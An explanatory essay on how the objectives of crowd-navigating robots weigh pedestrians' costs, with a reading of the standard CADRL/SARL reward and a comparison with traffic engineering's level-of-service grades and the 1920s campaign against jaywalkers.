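# Whose Costs Count in the Objectives of Robots That Move Among Crowds

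## How a robot's navigation objective is built and who is affected by it

Social robot navigation is the part of robotics that deals with machines that travel where people walk, such as delivery robots on sidewalks, carts in hospital corridors, and guides in museums and airports. The museum guides RHINO (Bonn, 1997) and MINERVA (Washington, 1998) were among the first, and they worked around visitors for weeks. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2023) note in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* that both robots' navigation software treated visitors as moving obstacles that did not react.

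*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behavior so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, and perhaps gets better. How well a robot meets this standard depends largely on its objective, the formula its software optimizes. A robot can delay, crowd or frighten a pedestrian (here, anyone else on the sidewalk or in the hall, including wheelchair users) without any effect on its score.

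### A weighted sum

Most objectives add up several terms. Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025), in *Social robot navigation*, give the usual form for a single moment of the trip:

r(s, a, s′) = w₁r₁(s, a, s′) + w₂r₂(s, a, s′) + …

Here s is the situation before the robot acts (where everyone is and how fast they are moving), a is the robot's action, and s′ is the situation afterwards. Each rᵢ scores one thing, such as progress toward the goal, a collision or a sharp turn. A term that penalizes the robot for coming near people or unsettling them is called a comfort cost, and designers often base it on proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another. Each w is a weight, a positive number that sets how much its term counts relative to the others. Some engineers write the objective as a reward to maximize and others as a cost to minimize, but the two differ only in sign.

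The weights in a navigation objective set how much travel time the robot will give up to avoid disturbing someone. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an objective adds 1 penalty point for every second of travel and 3 for brushing past somebody who is standing still, and that the robot takes the route with the fewest points. The direct route takes 8 seconds and brushes past one person, for a total of 11 points. The way around takes 10 seconds and disturbs no one, for a total of 10, so the robot goes around. If the designer cuts the penalty for brushing past someone from 3 points to 1, the direct route totals 9 points and the robot takes it. The designer has in effect valued one person's comfort at 3 seconds of robot time in the first case and 1 second in the second. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so at 10 points per second and 30 per brush, the robot would again go around.

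An effect with no term in the objective has a weight of zero. If no term measures how long a pedestrian stands aside, that delay adds nothing to the score, whether it lasts a second or a minute. Another term may happen to protect the pedestrian, as when a penalty for closeness keeps the robot back, but this protection is unreliable.

An engineer often sets the weights by hand. Alyassi and colleagues also describe methods that infer the weights from demonstrations, by looking for values that would make the robot behave as the demonstrator did. Francis and colleagues list eight principles of social navigation and suggest treating seven of them, including safety, comfort and politeness, as extra terms in the objective. The eighth, context, would set the weights. In their example, politeness matters less than arriving for a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor.

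No setting of the objective's weights is neutral. Mavrogiannis and colleagues expect safety and efficiency to form a Pareto front, a set of solutions on which improving one worsens the other, and they conclude that "optimize both" leaves the problem under-specified. Somebody has to choose a point on the front. Setting the weights is one way to do that, and it is a decision about other people even if the engineer doesn't think of it as one.

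### Planners and trained policies

Robots use objectives in two ways. One is in a planner, which calculates the objective while the robot is moving. It generates candidate movements, adds up the cost of each, steers by the low-cost ones, and repeats the process a fraction of a second later. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, includes a planner of this kind whose scoring terms, called "critics", are plug-ins that the user can tune or replace. According to the documentation of Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, a typical setting produces 1,000 candidate trajectories of 56 steps each, thirty times a second, and a display option colors them from green to red by cost.

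The alternative is to train a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses directly into a movement. (Engineers can also program a policy by hand.) The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which, as Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, describe it, the software finds by trial and error the policy that collects the most reward over time. Most of the trials happen in simulation. The quantity to maximize is the expected value of

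r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γʰrₕ

where rₜ is the reward at step t, h is the last step of the trial, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a penalty ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.

That sum counts later harm to bystanders less than immediate harm, and it doesn't count harm after step h at all. So if a trial ends when the robot reaches its goal, the sum leaves out any further delay to people still trying to get past one another behind the robot, even if the designer included a term for delay.

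The difference also matters to anyone auditing a robot. A planner's terms and weights are stored in a configuration, and changing a number there changes the robot's behavior the same day. A trained policy has no such list because the reward's weights were applied during training. An auditor therefore needs the training reward as well as the finished software, and altering a weight normally means training again. However, Alyassi and colleagues describe multi-objective methods that train one policy for many possible weightings, which lets the user adjust the balance between goals such as safety and speed after the robot is deployed.

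### What researchers report

A metric is a number that researchers compute to judge the robot's behavior. It need not appear in the objective. For example, a team can train a robot whose objective has no term for pedestrians' time and still measure how much of their time the robot took up.

Mavrogiannis and colleagues found that most metrics in the literature concern the robot's efficiency and safety. Francis and colleagues recommend nineteen hand-crafted metrics for social navigation, including the robot's success rate, time to goal, path length and smallest distance to a human. Only one of the nineteen, "aggregated time", counts how long anyone else takes to reach their destination. This seems at odds with their own definition of a socially navigating robot, though they also recommend surveying the people involved, which can capture what the metrics miss.

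Measuring a robot's effects on pedestrians as well as its own performance can change which robot looks better. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of encounters on sidewalks, at crossings and at bottlenecks, and reported separate results for the robot and for pedestrians. The pedestrian results covered travel time, walking distance, time spent standing, detours and clearance, the gap between the robot and the person. One robot swerved only when a conflict was imminent, while another pulled aside early and waited. The late swerver averaged 22.9 seconds a trip and the early yielder 28.4, partly because the early yielder ran out of time more often. The early yielder delayed pedestrians slightly less, adding 1.06 seconds to the average person's walk, compared with 1.25 for the late swerver. But it also collided with pedestrians in 5.4% of runs, compared with 2.6%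 for the late swerver.

Metrics can also shape objectives. Alyassi and colleagues describe automated tuning that adjusts reward weights during training until the robot does better on a chosen metric. If the metric omits pedestrians' time, nothing in the tuning favors adding it to the objective.

### Who bears the costs, and in what form

Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention and Resolution of Conflicts in Social Navigation*, define a conflict as a situation in which the robot and somebody else will collide unless at least one of them changes speed or direction. So in every conflict that ends well, someone has given something up. The candidates are more numerous than the two parties on the spot:

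- The operator, the company or institution that runs the robot, gains from fast trips and loses from slow ones. Terms for the robot's travel time stand in for this interest.
- The customer is waiting for the parcel, the meal or the medicine. The customer's interest mostly runs with the operator's, but not entirely. Francis and colleagues point out that somebody taking an object from a robot may want more detailed information about how it is going to move.
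- Some robots carry or guide a person. Alyassi and colleagues mention systems that aid visually impaired people and mobility devices that share control with their user. For a rider or a guided user, the robot's delay is their own delay, so a term for the robot's time covers them by default.
- Pedestrians nearby have to step aside, slow down, or put up with a machine passing close to them.
- People further back in the flow may never come near the robot. They lose time because the person in front of them stopped.

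That last group is easy to forget, partly because the robot's sensors may not reach them. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot surrounded by people classifies every path as unsafe and stays where it is, blocking or hindering those around it. A robot that stops in a narrow hall obstructs people, even though stopping may look considerate.

The costs include time, distance, effort, risk and unease. Time is the easiest to count. A detour also adds distance, which matters more to someone who walks with difficulty. Stopping and starting is easy for a person on foot but takes more effort for a person pushing a manual wheelchair, who has to get it rolling again. Risk includes both the chance of a collision and how bad it would be for that particular person. Unease can occur without any delay or contact. *Principles and Guidelines* treats comfort as the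 absence of annoyance and stress, and speed is one thing that disturbs it. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites experiments in which faster robots led pedestrians to report less comfort and to prefer more room when passing.

Reducing one of these costs can increase another, sometimes for different people. Mirsky and colleagues cite a study in which people felt comfortable with a robot moving at between 0.254 and 0.381 meters per second, compared with roughly 1 meter per second for a young person walking. Even at the top of that range, the robot takes more than four minutes to travel a 100-meter block. That slow pace is a loss for the operator, and it may also delay anyone stuck behind the robot on a sidewalk too narrow for overtaking.

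### How simulators move pedestrians

Since most policies learn in simulation, and many evaluations happen there, it matters how the simulated people walk. Two models turn up constantly.

The older is the social force model. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed that a pedestrian moves as if under a set of pushes and pulls. The forces are not physical. They stand for the person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. In simplified form:

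acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ + repulsion from other people + repulsion from walls

The first part, the attraction of the goal, draws walkers back to their preferred speed and direction over a relaxation time τ, which Helbing and Molnár set at 0.5 seconds. Preferred speeds in their simulation averaged 1.34 meters per second, so a person starting from a standstill is pulled toward the goal at about 2.7 m/s². The repulsion between people fades exponentially with distance. With their parameters, a stranger standing still pushes a walker away at roughly 2.6 m/s² from 0.3 meters, 0.9 from 0.6 meters and 0.1 from 1.2 meters, measured between the centers of the two people. The repulsion extends farther in the direction a stranger is moving, and anything outside the walker's field of view has half the influence. The full model also includes attractions, such as to friends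 or shop windows.

These few rules produced crowd patterns that people recognize from real life, though no simulated pedestrian planned them. Pedestrians heading the same way formed lanes. At a narrow door, once one person got through, others going the same way followed easily. The opposing group waited until its pressure stopped the stream and the direction of flow reversed.

The other model is ORCA, short for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, which Jur van den Berg and colleagues developed for groups of robots. It works with velocities instead of forces. When two agents are on course to collide within a set time, u is the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent it, and each agent supplies at least half, u/2. Each then chooses the velocity closest to its preferred one that satisfies this condition for every neighbor. If two walkers approaching head-on need 0.4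 meters per second of sideways movement between them, each contributes 0.2. They don't need to communicate, because each assumes that the other is following the same rule. If one doesn't supply its half, the other's half may not be enough to prevent a collision.

*PopNavShift* included a third robot, which ran on ORCA. It averaged 24.2 seconds a trip and added 0.65 seconds to the average pedestrian's walk, the smallest delay of the three, but it hit walls or other fixtures in 7.1% of runs. The simulated pedestrians also ran on ORCA, which may make the result look better than it should.

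Both models simplify how real crowds behave. Mavrogiannis and colleagues object that crowd simulators tend to have everyone follow the same rule and know the state of all their neighbors, and that planners commonly represent people as identical disks. According to Alyassi and colleagues, pedestrians in some simulators ignore the robot entirely, and robots trained among them become overcautious. Even Tan and colleagues, who set out to vary their pedestrians, represented each one as a disk. Pedestrians whose records mentioned a mobility limitation had a lower top speed, but the simulation did not model the shape of a wheelchair or any other assistive device.

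### One robot, three pedestrians

An invented case makes the choices concrete. A delivery robot on a narrow sidewalk meets a commuter, an older walker and a wheelchair user, and it can either pass them or wait. If it passes, it never comes closer than 0.25 meters to anyone. The times, none of them measurements, are these:

| | Robot PASSES | Robot WAITS |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arrives after | 10 s | 16 s |
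| Delay to the commuter | 0 s | 0 s |
| Delay to the older walker | 2 s | 0 s |
| Delay to the wheelchair user | 7 s | 0 s |

The table records only time. It does not show how the older walker feels about a machine passing 0.25 meters away, or whether the wheelchair user spends those 7 seconds sitting still or backing up to a driveway to make room.

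## How traffic engineers came to count vehicle delay, and what followed

Traffic engineers had to decide whose time to count long before anyone wrote an objective for a sidewalk robot. They mostly counted vehicles' time when judging how well a city street was working. That choice spread from a technical manual into planning law, and American cities have spent decades trying to correct it. The comparison between cars and robots is imperfect, but the designers of a robot's objective face many of the same choices.

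### A grade for roads

The Highway Capacity Manual is the standard American reference for working out how much traffic a road can carry. Its first edition appeared in 1950, shortly before the United States began building the Interstate highways. In *Exploration and Implications of Multimodal Street Performance Metrics*, Brozen, Huff and colleagues (2014) attribute some of the manual's influence to that timing. The second edition, in 1965, introduced level of service, a grade from A to F. In its simplest form, the grade was based on the number of vehicles using the road divided by the number the road could carry.

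Engineers now grade a junction with traffic lights by delay. They estimate the average time a vehicle loses to the signal, including time spent slowing down and moving off. An average of up to 10 seconds earns an A. The limit is 20 seconds for a B, 35 for a C, 55 for a D and 80 for an E. Anything longer is an F, as McCahill notes in *Moving from LOS to VMT is more complicated than it might seem*.

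### How a grade became a reason to widen roads

Grades describe traffic, but governments made them binding by adopting minimum grades and checking proposed buildings against them. Kittelson and Roess, two traffic engineers whom Brozen and colleagues quote, complained that the manual was in effect changing legislation, a role they called "completely unintended and quite troubling".

Automobile level of service was the main measure of a project's transportation impact under California's environmental review law for nearly 50 years, according to *Can We Align VMT and LOS Analysis and Mitigation?* (Barbour, Volker and Kaeppelin, 2024). Suppose a city sets D as its minimum grade, and a developer proposes apartments near a junction where delay averages 52 seconds. A consultant forecasts that the new residents' cars will raise the average to 57 seconds. The grade falls to E, so the city classes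 this as a significant environmental impact, and the developer has to reduce it if feasible, usually at the developer's own expense. Barbour and colleagues list the usual remedies: retiming or adding signals, adding turn lanes, and widening the road.

Extra lanes make each crossing longer for pedestrians. They can also fail to reduce delay, because widening a road often leads people to drive more. Judging projects by delay also made it easier to build on the edge of a city than in the middle. Streetsblog's *Beyond "Level of Service"* explains that traffic from an outlying development spreads over a wide area, so it adds little congestion at any one junction. As these developments accumulate, everyone drives farther, so engineers who were reducing delay one junction at a time helped to increase traffic overall.

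### What average vehicle delay leaves out

Because the grade is based on average delay per vehicle, a bus with 40 passengers and a car with only a driver affect it equally if each waits a minute. The average leaves out people on foot, so an engineer can lengthen their wait without worsening the grade.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a city retimes a signal to give pedestrians more time to cross. Over an hour, 800 cars, carrying an average of 1.2 people, lose 4 seconds each, and 1,500 pedestrians save 6 seconds each.

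| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle delay | 800 × 4 | 3,200 vehicle-seconds added |
| Delay to people in cars | 800 × 1.2 × 4 | 3,840 person-seconds added |
| Delay to pedestrians | 1,500 × 6 | 9,000 person-seconds saved |
| Delay to everyone | 9,000 − 3,840 | 5,160 person-seconds saved |

The change increases vehicle delay but clearly saves people time overall. If the average vehicle delay was 53 seconds before, it is now 57, and the junction's grade drops from D to E. If 10 of the 800 vehicles are buses carrying 40 people each, the added vehicle delay is still 3,200 vehicle-seconds, but the added delay to people in vehicles rises from 3,840 person-seconds to 5,392.

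Counting people doesn't always favor pedestrians. With fewer than 640 pedestrians an hour, the per-person total would also go against the new signal timing. Counting people also assumes that a second is worth the same to a driver in a warm car as to someone standing in the rain. That is a judgement too, but the total at least includes everyone.

The letter grades add another judgement. If a city's minimum grade is D, it accepts an increase in delay from 36 to 54 seconds, which stays within D, but objects to an increase from 54 to 56, which lowers the grade to E. Nothing about the traffic makes 55 seconds the right boundary or D the right minimum. *Re-Examining Level of Service as a Measure of Effectiveness for Roadway Improvements* (Weiss, Buckmaster and Carbee, 2025) reproduces the Ohio transportation department's targets: B for a freeway in flat countryside, C or D for one in a city, and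 D for local roads. The department also tells designers to use their own judgement. Yolo County in California explicitly allows an F because, Streetsblog reports, it puts walkability ahead of drivers' speed. A 90-second average delay could therefore require road works in one county and be acceptable in another.

Engineers also commonly grade a road at its busiest hour, and a road that earns a good grade then has more lanes than it needs for the rest of the day. Weiss and colleagues describe a 2023 national guide that instead calls for the street layout that works best for all kinds of travel over 24 hours.

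### Attempts to grade walking

One way to fix the system was to grade conditions for pedestrians separately. In the early 1970s the American engineer John Fruin graded walkways by the space available to each person. Twelve people on a 60-square-meter walkway have 5 square meters each, and the grade falls as that figure shrinks. This is a sensible way to judge a packed station passage. It works less well on a street, where a sidewalk so unpleasant that everyone avoids it would get an excellent grade. It would also leave out most of a robot's effects on people, because a robot that makes someone stop or step off the curb hardly changes the area per person.

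The 2010 edition of the Highway Capacity Manual combined crowding with other measures. Huff and Liggett examine its formulas in *Highway Capacity Manual's Method for Calculating Bicycle and Pedestrian Levels of Service*. A stretch of sidewalk receives the worse of two scores, one for crowding and one for quality. The quality score depends heavily on the width of the walking area and its distance from vehicles. At a crossing, the number of traffic lanes usually matters most.

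The crossing method does include an estimate of how long pedestrians wait:

average wait = (C − g)² / 2C

Here C is the length of the signal's cycle and g is the part of it in which people can start to cross. Someone who arrives at a random moment has a (C − g)/C chance of waiting, and those who wait do so for (C − g)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the formula. With a 90-second cycle and 10 seconds in which to start, the average wait across everyone who arrives is about 36 seconds.

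But the wait then has almost no effect on the grade. Lower scores are better, and each of the middle grades covers a range of 0.75 points. Huff and Liggett found that another full minute of waiting worsens the score by only 5% of a grade, or about 0.04 points. The term for lanes is 0.681 × (number of lanes)^0.514, so a four-lane crossing scores about 0.42 points worse than a two-lane crossing, which is about eleven times the effect of the extra minute. A city could adopt this grade to protect pedestrians and still make each of them wait another minute with almost no change in the score.

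Filling every parking space along the street improves the sidewalk's score more than paving the sidewalk does. At crossings with islands that separate right-turning traffic, more traffic can improve the grade, which Huff and Liggett attribute to an apparent mathematical error. Curb ramps don't affect the crossing score, although a missing ramp can make a crossing unusable for someone in a wheelchair.

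The pedestrian formulas came from two studies in Florida, with about 75 participants in Pensacola and 46 in Sarasota. Participants walked a course on public streets and gave each part a letter grade, and the researchers fitted a formula to the grades. As far as Huff and Liggett could find, nobody tested the formulas on other streets or other people.

Brozen and colleagues compared the 2010 method with two that cities had developed, using five street segments. The three methods gave fairly similar scores to streets that were good for walking and cycling, but the scores differed more on worse streets, sometimes radically. This is awkward because a city presumably needs the grade most on its bad streets. Brozen and colleagues also object to single scores in general, because one number can hide large differences among the people it covers, even when they all use the same mode of travel.

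Jeffrey Tumlin, a transportation consultant, objects to giving each kind of traveler a grade at all. He told Streetsblog that the method applies "the narrow thinking around delay for cars" to everyone else. Cars need space between them, so the method treats crowding on transit as bad too. A new building in the middle of town therefore loses points for filling the buses, while one in a distant field loses none because hardly anybody there takes the bus.

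Tumlin's objection fits crowding grades such as Fruin's better than it fits the 2010 crossing grade, which has nearly the opposite fault. He says pedestrians care about the wait for a green light, as well as comfort and how often they find a place to cross. He would have each community choose measures that match what it wants from a particular street. That seems right, but it gives up the convenience of a single scale for every street in the country, which made level of service popular.

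### California replaces delay with distance

In 2013, California passed Senate Bill 743, which removed automobile delay from the state's environmental reviews. State regulators replaced it with vehicle miles traveled, the total distance people drive, and local governments had to comply by July 2020. For housing, the state's guidance suggests a threshold of 15% below the existing average distance per resident. The apartments near the busy junction may now pass easily, while homes on the edge of the city are more likely to need changes.

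The law removed one reason to widen roads, but it didn't add pedestrians' time to the review. Vehicle miles traveled measures how far people drive, so it doesn't change when people wait longer at the curb. Similarly, removing a robot's reward for speed doesn't penalize the robot for delaying people.

The old measure also stayed in use. Barbour and colleagues surveyed California's planning directors in spring 2024 and heard from 94 cities and counties, only 17% of the state's localities, with large cities over-represented. Of the respondents, 83% still required a level-of-service analysis for new development, outside the environmental review, and 79% had not relaxed their standards since the change. ITE Western District's *How Have Traffic Studies Evolved In Response to SB 743*, a set of conference slides by engineers, shows a similar pattern. Among California's 100 largest cities, about 40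 had posted guidelines online, and most of those asked for a study of miles driven plus a local study that used level of service.

California's cities evidently found it much easier to add a new measure than to give up the old one, and McCahill gives a practical reason for this. Engineers still need some measure of delay to time signals or predict how a new building will affect nearby traffic. He compares level of service to a patient's temperature, which is worth knowing but isn't enough to choose a treatment. Most localities in the survey saw no conflict between the old measure and the new one. Others reported conflicts, including the familiar one that adding road capacity to reduce delay also increases driving.

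### How pedestrians came to give way

By 1965, when engineers began grading roads, most Americans took it for granted that streets were mainly for vehicles. But *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes American city streets of the 1910s as public space, open to anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct others. Children played in them and people crossed wherever they liked. Most judges defended these habits, and the usual response to the danger from cars was to slow them down. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour.

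In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The local car industry paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by a wide margin. Norton argues that the scare convinced carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs that they had to change what people thought streets were for and make pedestrians responsible for their own safety.

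Motoring groups promoted "jaywalker" as a name for anyone who crossed a street in the wrong place. A jay was a country bumpkin, and the word "jaywalker" had first applied to people who got in the way of others on the sidewalk. In 1925 Los Angeles began enforcing a code that required downtown pedestrians to use crosswalks and obey signals. The code had been drafted for a commission that car interests dominated. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders, so that bystanders would laugh at them, instead of issuing fines. E. B. Lefferts, the automobile club's organizer, believed that ridicule worked far better than any other method. Other cities copied the code.

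In return, the code let pedestrians at crossings without signals raise a hand to stop oncoming cars. Hardly anybody tried it because, as the *Los Angeles Times* observed, no pedestrian believed the cars would stop.

The industry also took charge of some of the accident statistics. A national association of carmakers gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents, collected the completed forms, drew its own conclusions about blame, and sent the statistics back for publication. Before the first forms had come in, George Graham, who ran the scheme, said that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. By late 1924, a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90% of all accidents.

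In 1925, I. C. Moller, the deputy traffic director of Washington, D.C., worried that a campaign against jaywalkers would make pedestrians think the city meant to "slow them down in order to speed up motor vehicle traffic".

### The dispute over the jaywalking analogy

Urbanists now cite this history often, and Andrew Miller, who writes the transportation newsletter *Changing Lanes*, thinks they do it too readily. In *The Jaywalking Analogy Is Making Us Stupid*, Miller (2026) accepts that planning around cars did lasting harm to cities. But he argues that when someone raises a concern about how pedestrians behave near automated vehicles, readers reflexively liken it to the campaigns of the 1920s and reject it without looking at the evidence.

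Miller had his own experience in mind. In August 2025, Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argued that some pedestrians were exploiting driverless taxis that always stop, and that the delays would harm passengers and everyone stuck behind the taxis. Lloyd Alter replied in September with an essay on whether robotaxis would bring "Jaywalking 2.0". By Miller's account, Alter argued that laws everywhere favor drivers, so any response to the problem would end with cities fencing off, criminalizing or surveilling pedestrians.

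Alter's fear has some basis. In 2018 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose fund invested in driverless start-ups, said his message to the public was "Please be lawful and please be considerate". Streetsblog's *If Self-Driving Cars Can't Detect Jaywalkers, They Shouldn't Be on the Roads* (2018) interpreted this as telling pedestrians to change their behavior to suit the software. A year later, Streetsblog's *Autonomous Car Industry's Frightening Vision for Cities* (2019) relayed a car-industry official's suggestion that cities could put gates at street corners and open them periodically to let people cross. The journalist who first reported the idea dismissed it as unlikely.

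The law has recently moved the other way, though. Virginia, Denver, California and New York City decriminalized jaywalking between 2020 and 2024, according to Changing Lanes. Miller also thought that automatic fines based on facial recognition would never be politically possible in the West, and that separate lanes for robotaxis would take too long to build in existing cities.

Miller is right that the history of the 1920s can't settle whether a particular delay today is real, or who suffers from it. The passenger in a robotaxi may be a nurse on the way to a shift, and a count of people's time has to include the nurse's. But his preferred remedy was social pressure, including a loud alarm or a remote operator who would shame the offender over a loudspeaker. This closely resembles what the Los Angeles police did with their whistles, and the comparison seems fair even after careful consideration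 of his evidence.

### Where sidewalk robots resemble cars

Like a car in 1920, a sidewalk robot is a newcomer to a space that people already use, and its operator gains when it moves quickly. But the robot is much less dangerous. Using illustrative weights, a 50-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 meters per second, a brisk walk, has about 56 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500-kilogram car at 30 miles per hour has about 135,000, roughly 2,400 times as much. Norton concludes that motorists' most persuasive claim to the road was the physical threat they posed. A small, slow robot can't clear a sidewalk that way, although it could still knock over somebody who is unsteady.

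The sidewalk case is worse in another respect. Pedestrians who gave up the roadway still had the sidewalk, but a person who has to get out of a robot's way on the sidewalk may have nowhere to go except the road.

The total delay also depends on the number of robots. If a robot meets 200 people a day and delays each of them by 2 seconds, the total is under 7 minutes. If a city has 500 of these robots, the total is about 56 hours a day, spread across so many people that few would think of complaining. The delay per meeting may also rise once the robots are common enough to get in one another's way.

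Robots are much easier to control than cars were. The Cincinnati proposal would have needed a device on every car in the city, whereas a robot's operator can cap the speed of a whole fleet in software. The newsletter Apperceptive notes that automated vehicles hold a steady, slow speed better than human drivers and stop more quickly for obstacles, and suggests that they and delivery robots could suit the narrow, mixed streets that urbanists want. But because the whole fleet runs the same software, a badly chosen weight in its objective causes problems everywhere the fleet operates, not just where one careless driver goes.

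Robots may also replace car trips. If a robot brings a dinner that would otherwise have come by car, the street has one fewer car on it, which benefits pedestrians too. There is no such benefit if the robot replaces a courier on foot or on a bicycle, or a meal the customer would have cooked at home. An operator that claims this benefit therefore needs to show what its robots replaced. Even then, the people who benefit may not be the people who are delayed, because removing a car helps everyone along its route, while the robot delays people using the sidewalk.

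### Questions for a robot's objective

The history of level of service suggests some questions for anyone who writes or audits a robot's objective:

- Whose delay does it count? A term for the robot's time to its goal is the equivalent of vehicle delay. An auditor should look for a term that contains somebody else's time, and check whether it covers people the robot never comes close to.
- Does it count vehicles or people? Software that treats a family walking together as one obstacle may charge the robot once for delaying four people, much as the junction grade counts a full bus once.
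- Where is the threshold, and who chose it? Many comfort costs start only when the clearance falls below a set distance. That distance is as much a choice as the 55-second limit for a D.
- What can change for a pedestrian without changing the score? The 2010 crossing grade was the same with or without a curb ramp. Likewise, a score based on time alone can't tell whether the wheelchair user in the earlier sidewalk example waited or had to back up.
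- Who adapts? If people learn to step aside early, the robot will record faster trips and fewer conflicts, and its operator may report this as an improvement in the software. It also matters who fills in the form after a collision, and whether that form has a place for the pedestrian's account.

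## Reading the standard reward term by term

Many researchers who train robots to move through crowds start from the same short reward. It first appeared in CADRL, a method for steering robots around one another without communication, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed at MIT. In Lausanne, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, then used it for SARL, which steers one robot through a crowd of people. (Yu Fan Chen led the first team and Changan Chen the second.)

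At each step, the software goes down this list and applies the first line that fits. The variable d is the clearance, in meters, between the robot and the nearest person.

| What happens during the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot hits someone | −0.25 |
| The nearest person is less than 0.2 m away | −0.1 + d/2 |
| The robot reaches its goal | +1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The penalty for closeness is 0.1 just short of contact, 0.05 at 0.1 meters, and zero from 0.2 meters outward.

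The MIT paper prints the second line as −0.1 − d/2, which is presumably a misprint, because it would penalize a robot more for staying 0.19 meters away from someone than for almost touching them. The Lausanne paper has a plus sign, but *Reward Shaping with Subgoals for Social Navigation* (2021) repeats the minus, so an auditor should read the code as well as the paper.

Finally, both teams discount future rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives t seconds from now by γ^(t × v), where v is the robot's preferred speed in meters per second. SARL sets γ at 0.9, so for a robot that prefers to travel at 1 meter per second, each second of delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by 10%.

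### The formula in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use this reward, sometimes with the original numbers. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) keeps all four lines and adds an incentive for smoother curves. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal reward and the 0.2-meter distance but penalizes hitting a person more than hitting an object. *KinematicRL* (2026) subtracts 0.01 for each ordinary step, so slow trips directly reduce the total reward.

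*Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *NavIsaacLab* (2026) use larger numbers than the standard reward and reward the robot for every meter of progress. *EmoBipedNav* (Zhu, Raju and colleagues, 2025) trains a two-legged robot to keep farther from people who look angry or sad than from people who look happy.

| | Goal | Hitting a person | Closeness penalty starts at | Added terms |
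|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | +1 | −0.25 | 0.2 m | none |
| Zhou and colleagues | +1 | −0.25 | 0.2 m | smooth curves |
| Van Der Meer and colleagues | +1 | −0.5 | 0.2 m | progress, turning |
| Shen and colleagues | +10 | −20 | 0.25 m | progress, time |
| *NavIsaacLab* | +20 | −20 | 0.9 m | progress, turning |
| Zhu and colleagues | +0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 to 0.5 m | progress |

Two other papers depart further from the original. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) sets a separate discomfort distance and penalty for each type of thing the robot might meet. This at least lets the designer specify that some people need more room than others. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) uses seven terms at every step, including one that rewards the robot for stopping when somebody is close in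 front of it.

### Whose cost each term measures

| Term | What the software measures | Whose cost it is |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, discounted | How soon the robot arrives | The operator's and the customer's |
| Charge per step | How long the robot takes | The operator's and the customer's |
| Progress | Meters gained toward the goal | The operator's, though it is mainly a training aid |
| Smoothness or turning | Changes in the robot's direction | The operator's (energy), and partly that of pedestrians, who find smooth motion easier to predict |
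| Collision | Contact | The pedestrian's and the operator's |
| Closeness | Clearance to the nearest person | That pedestrian's |
| Yielding | The robot's speed when someone is in front | The pedestrian in front |

The collision term depends on who the designer thinks is to blame. Vaglio and colleagues deduct 50 points if the robot drives into somebody it should have stopped for, but only 3.5 if the robot is almost stationary or the person is outside the zone in front of it. Distinguishing between collisions this way makes sense for teaching a robot what it can control. But a person who falls over the robot is hurt just as badly when the deduction is 3.5 points, which is less than the 9 points deducted for running out of time.

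None of the collision penalties depends on who the robot hits, so a bump that a commuter shrugs off gets the same penalty as one that knocks over the older walker.

### Only the nearest person counts

Since d is the clearance to the nearest person, the robot can crowd anyone else at the same moment for free. Suppose one route takes it 0.1 meters from a single person and another takes it between four people, 0.12 meters from each. The first route costs 0.05 a step and the second costs 0.04, so the robot goes between the four. (If it passed the four one after another, it would pay for each of them.)

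Zhu and colleagues made a similar choice. Their robot loses 0.1 points for a step inside somebody's discomfort zone. They apply this penalty only once per step, however many zones the robot has entered, "to avoid learning a conservative navigation policy". The same single penalty also covers static obstacles, so a robot already too close to a pillar can crowd a person standing beside the pillar without losing more points.

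Vaglio and colleagues instead add up a penalty for every pedestrian within 0.5 meters and increase it with the robot's speed. Their trained robot still reached its goal in 95% of test runs.

### Twenty centimeters is very close

The standard discomfort distance, 0.2 meters, is about the length of an adult's hand. In *SocNavGym*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023) set the edge of personal space at 0.45 meters when they evaluate a robot's behavior. They object that designers choose the distance in the reward arbitrarily, and that the penalty is the same whether the robot approaches from in front or from behind.

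The 0.2-meter threshold matters more because CADRL's robots came that close routinely, not just in emergencies. Early in training, two simulated robots passed each other with about 0.4 meters between them. By the end the gap had shrunk to 0.2 meters, and in random tests with two robots the smallest separation averaged 0.199 meters. The MIT team presented the tighter paths as an improvement, and by the standard of the reward they were, because extra distance beyond 0.2 meters earned nothing and could add travel time.

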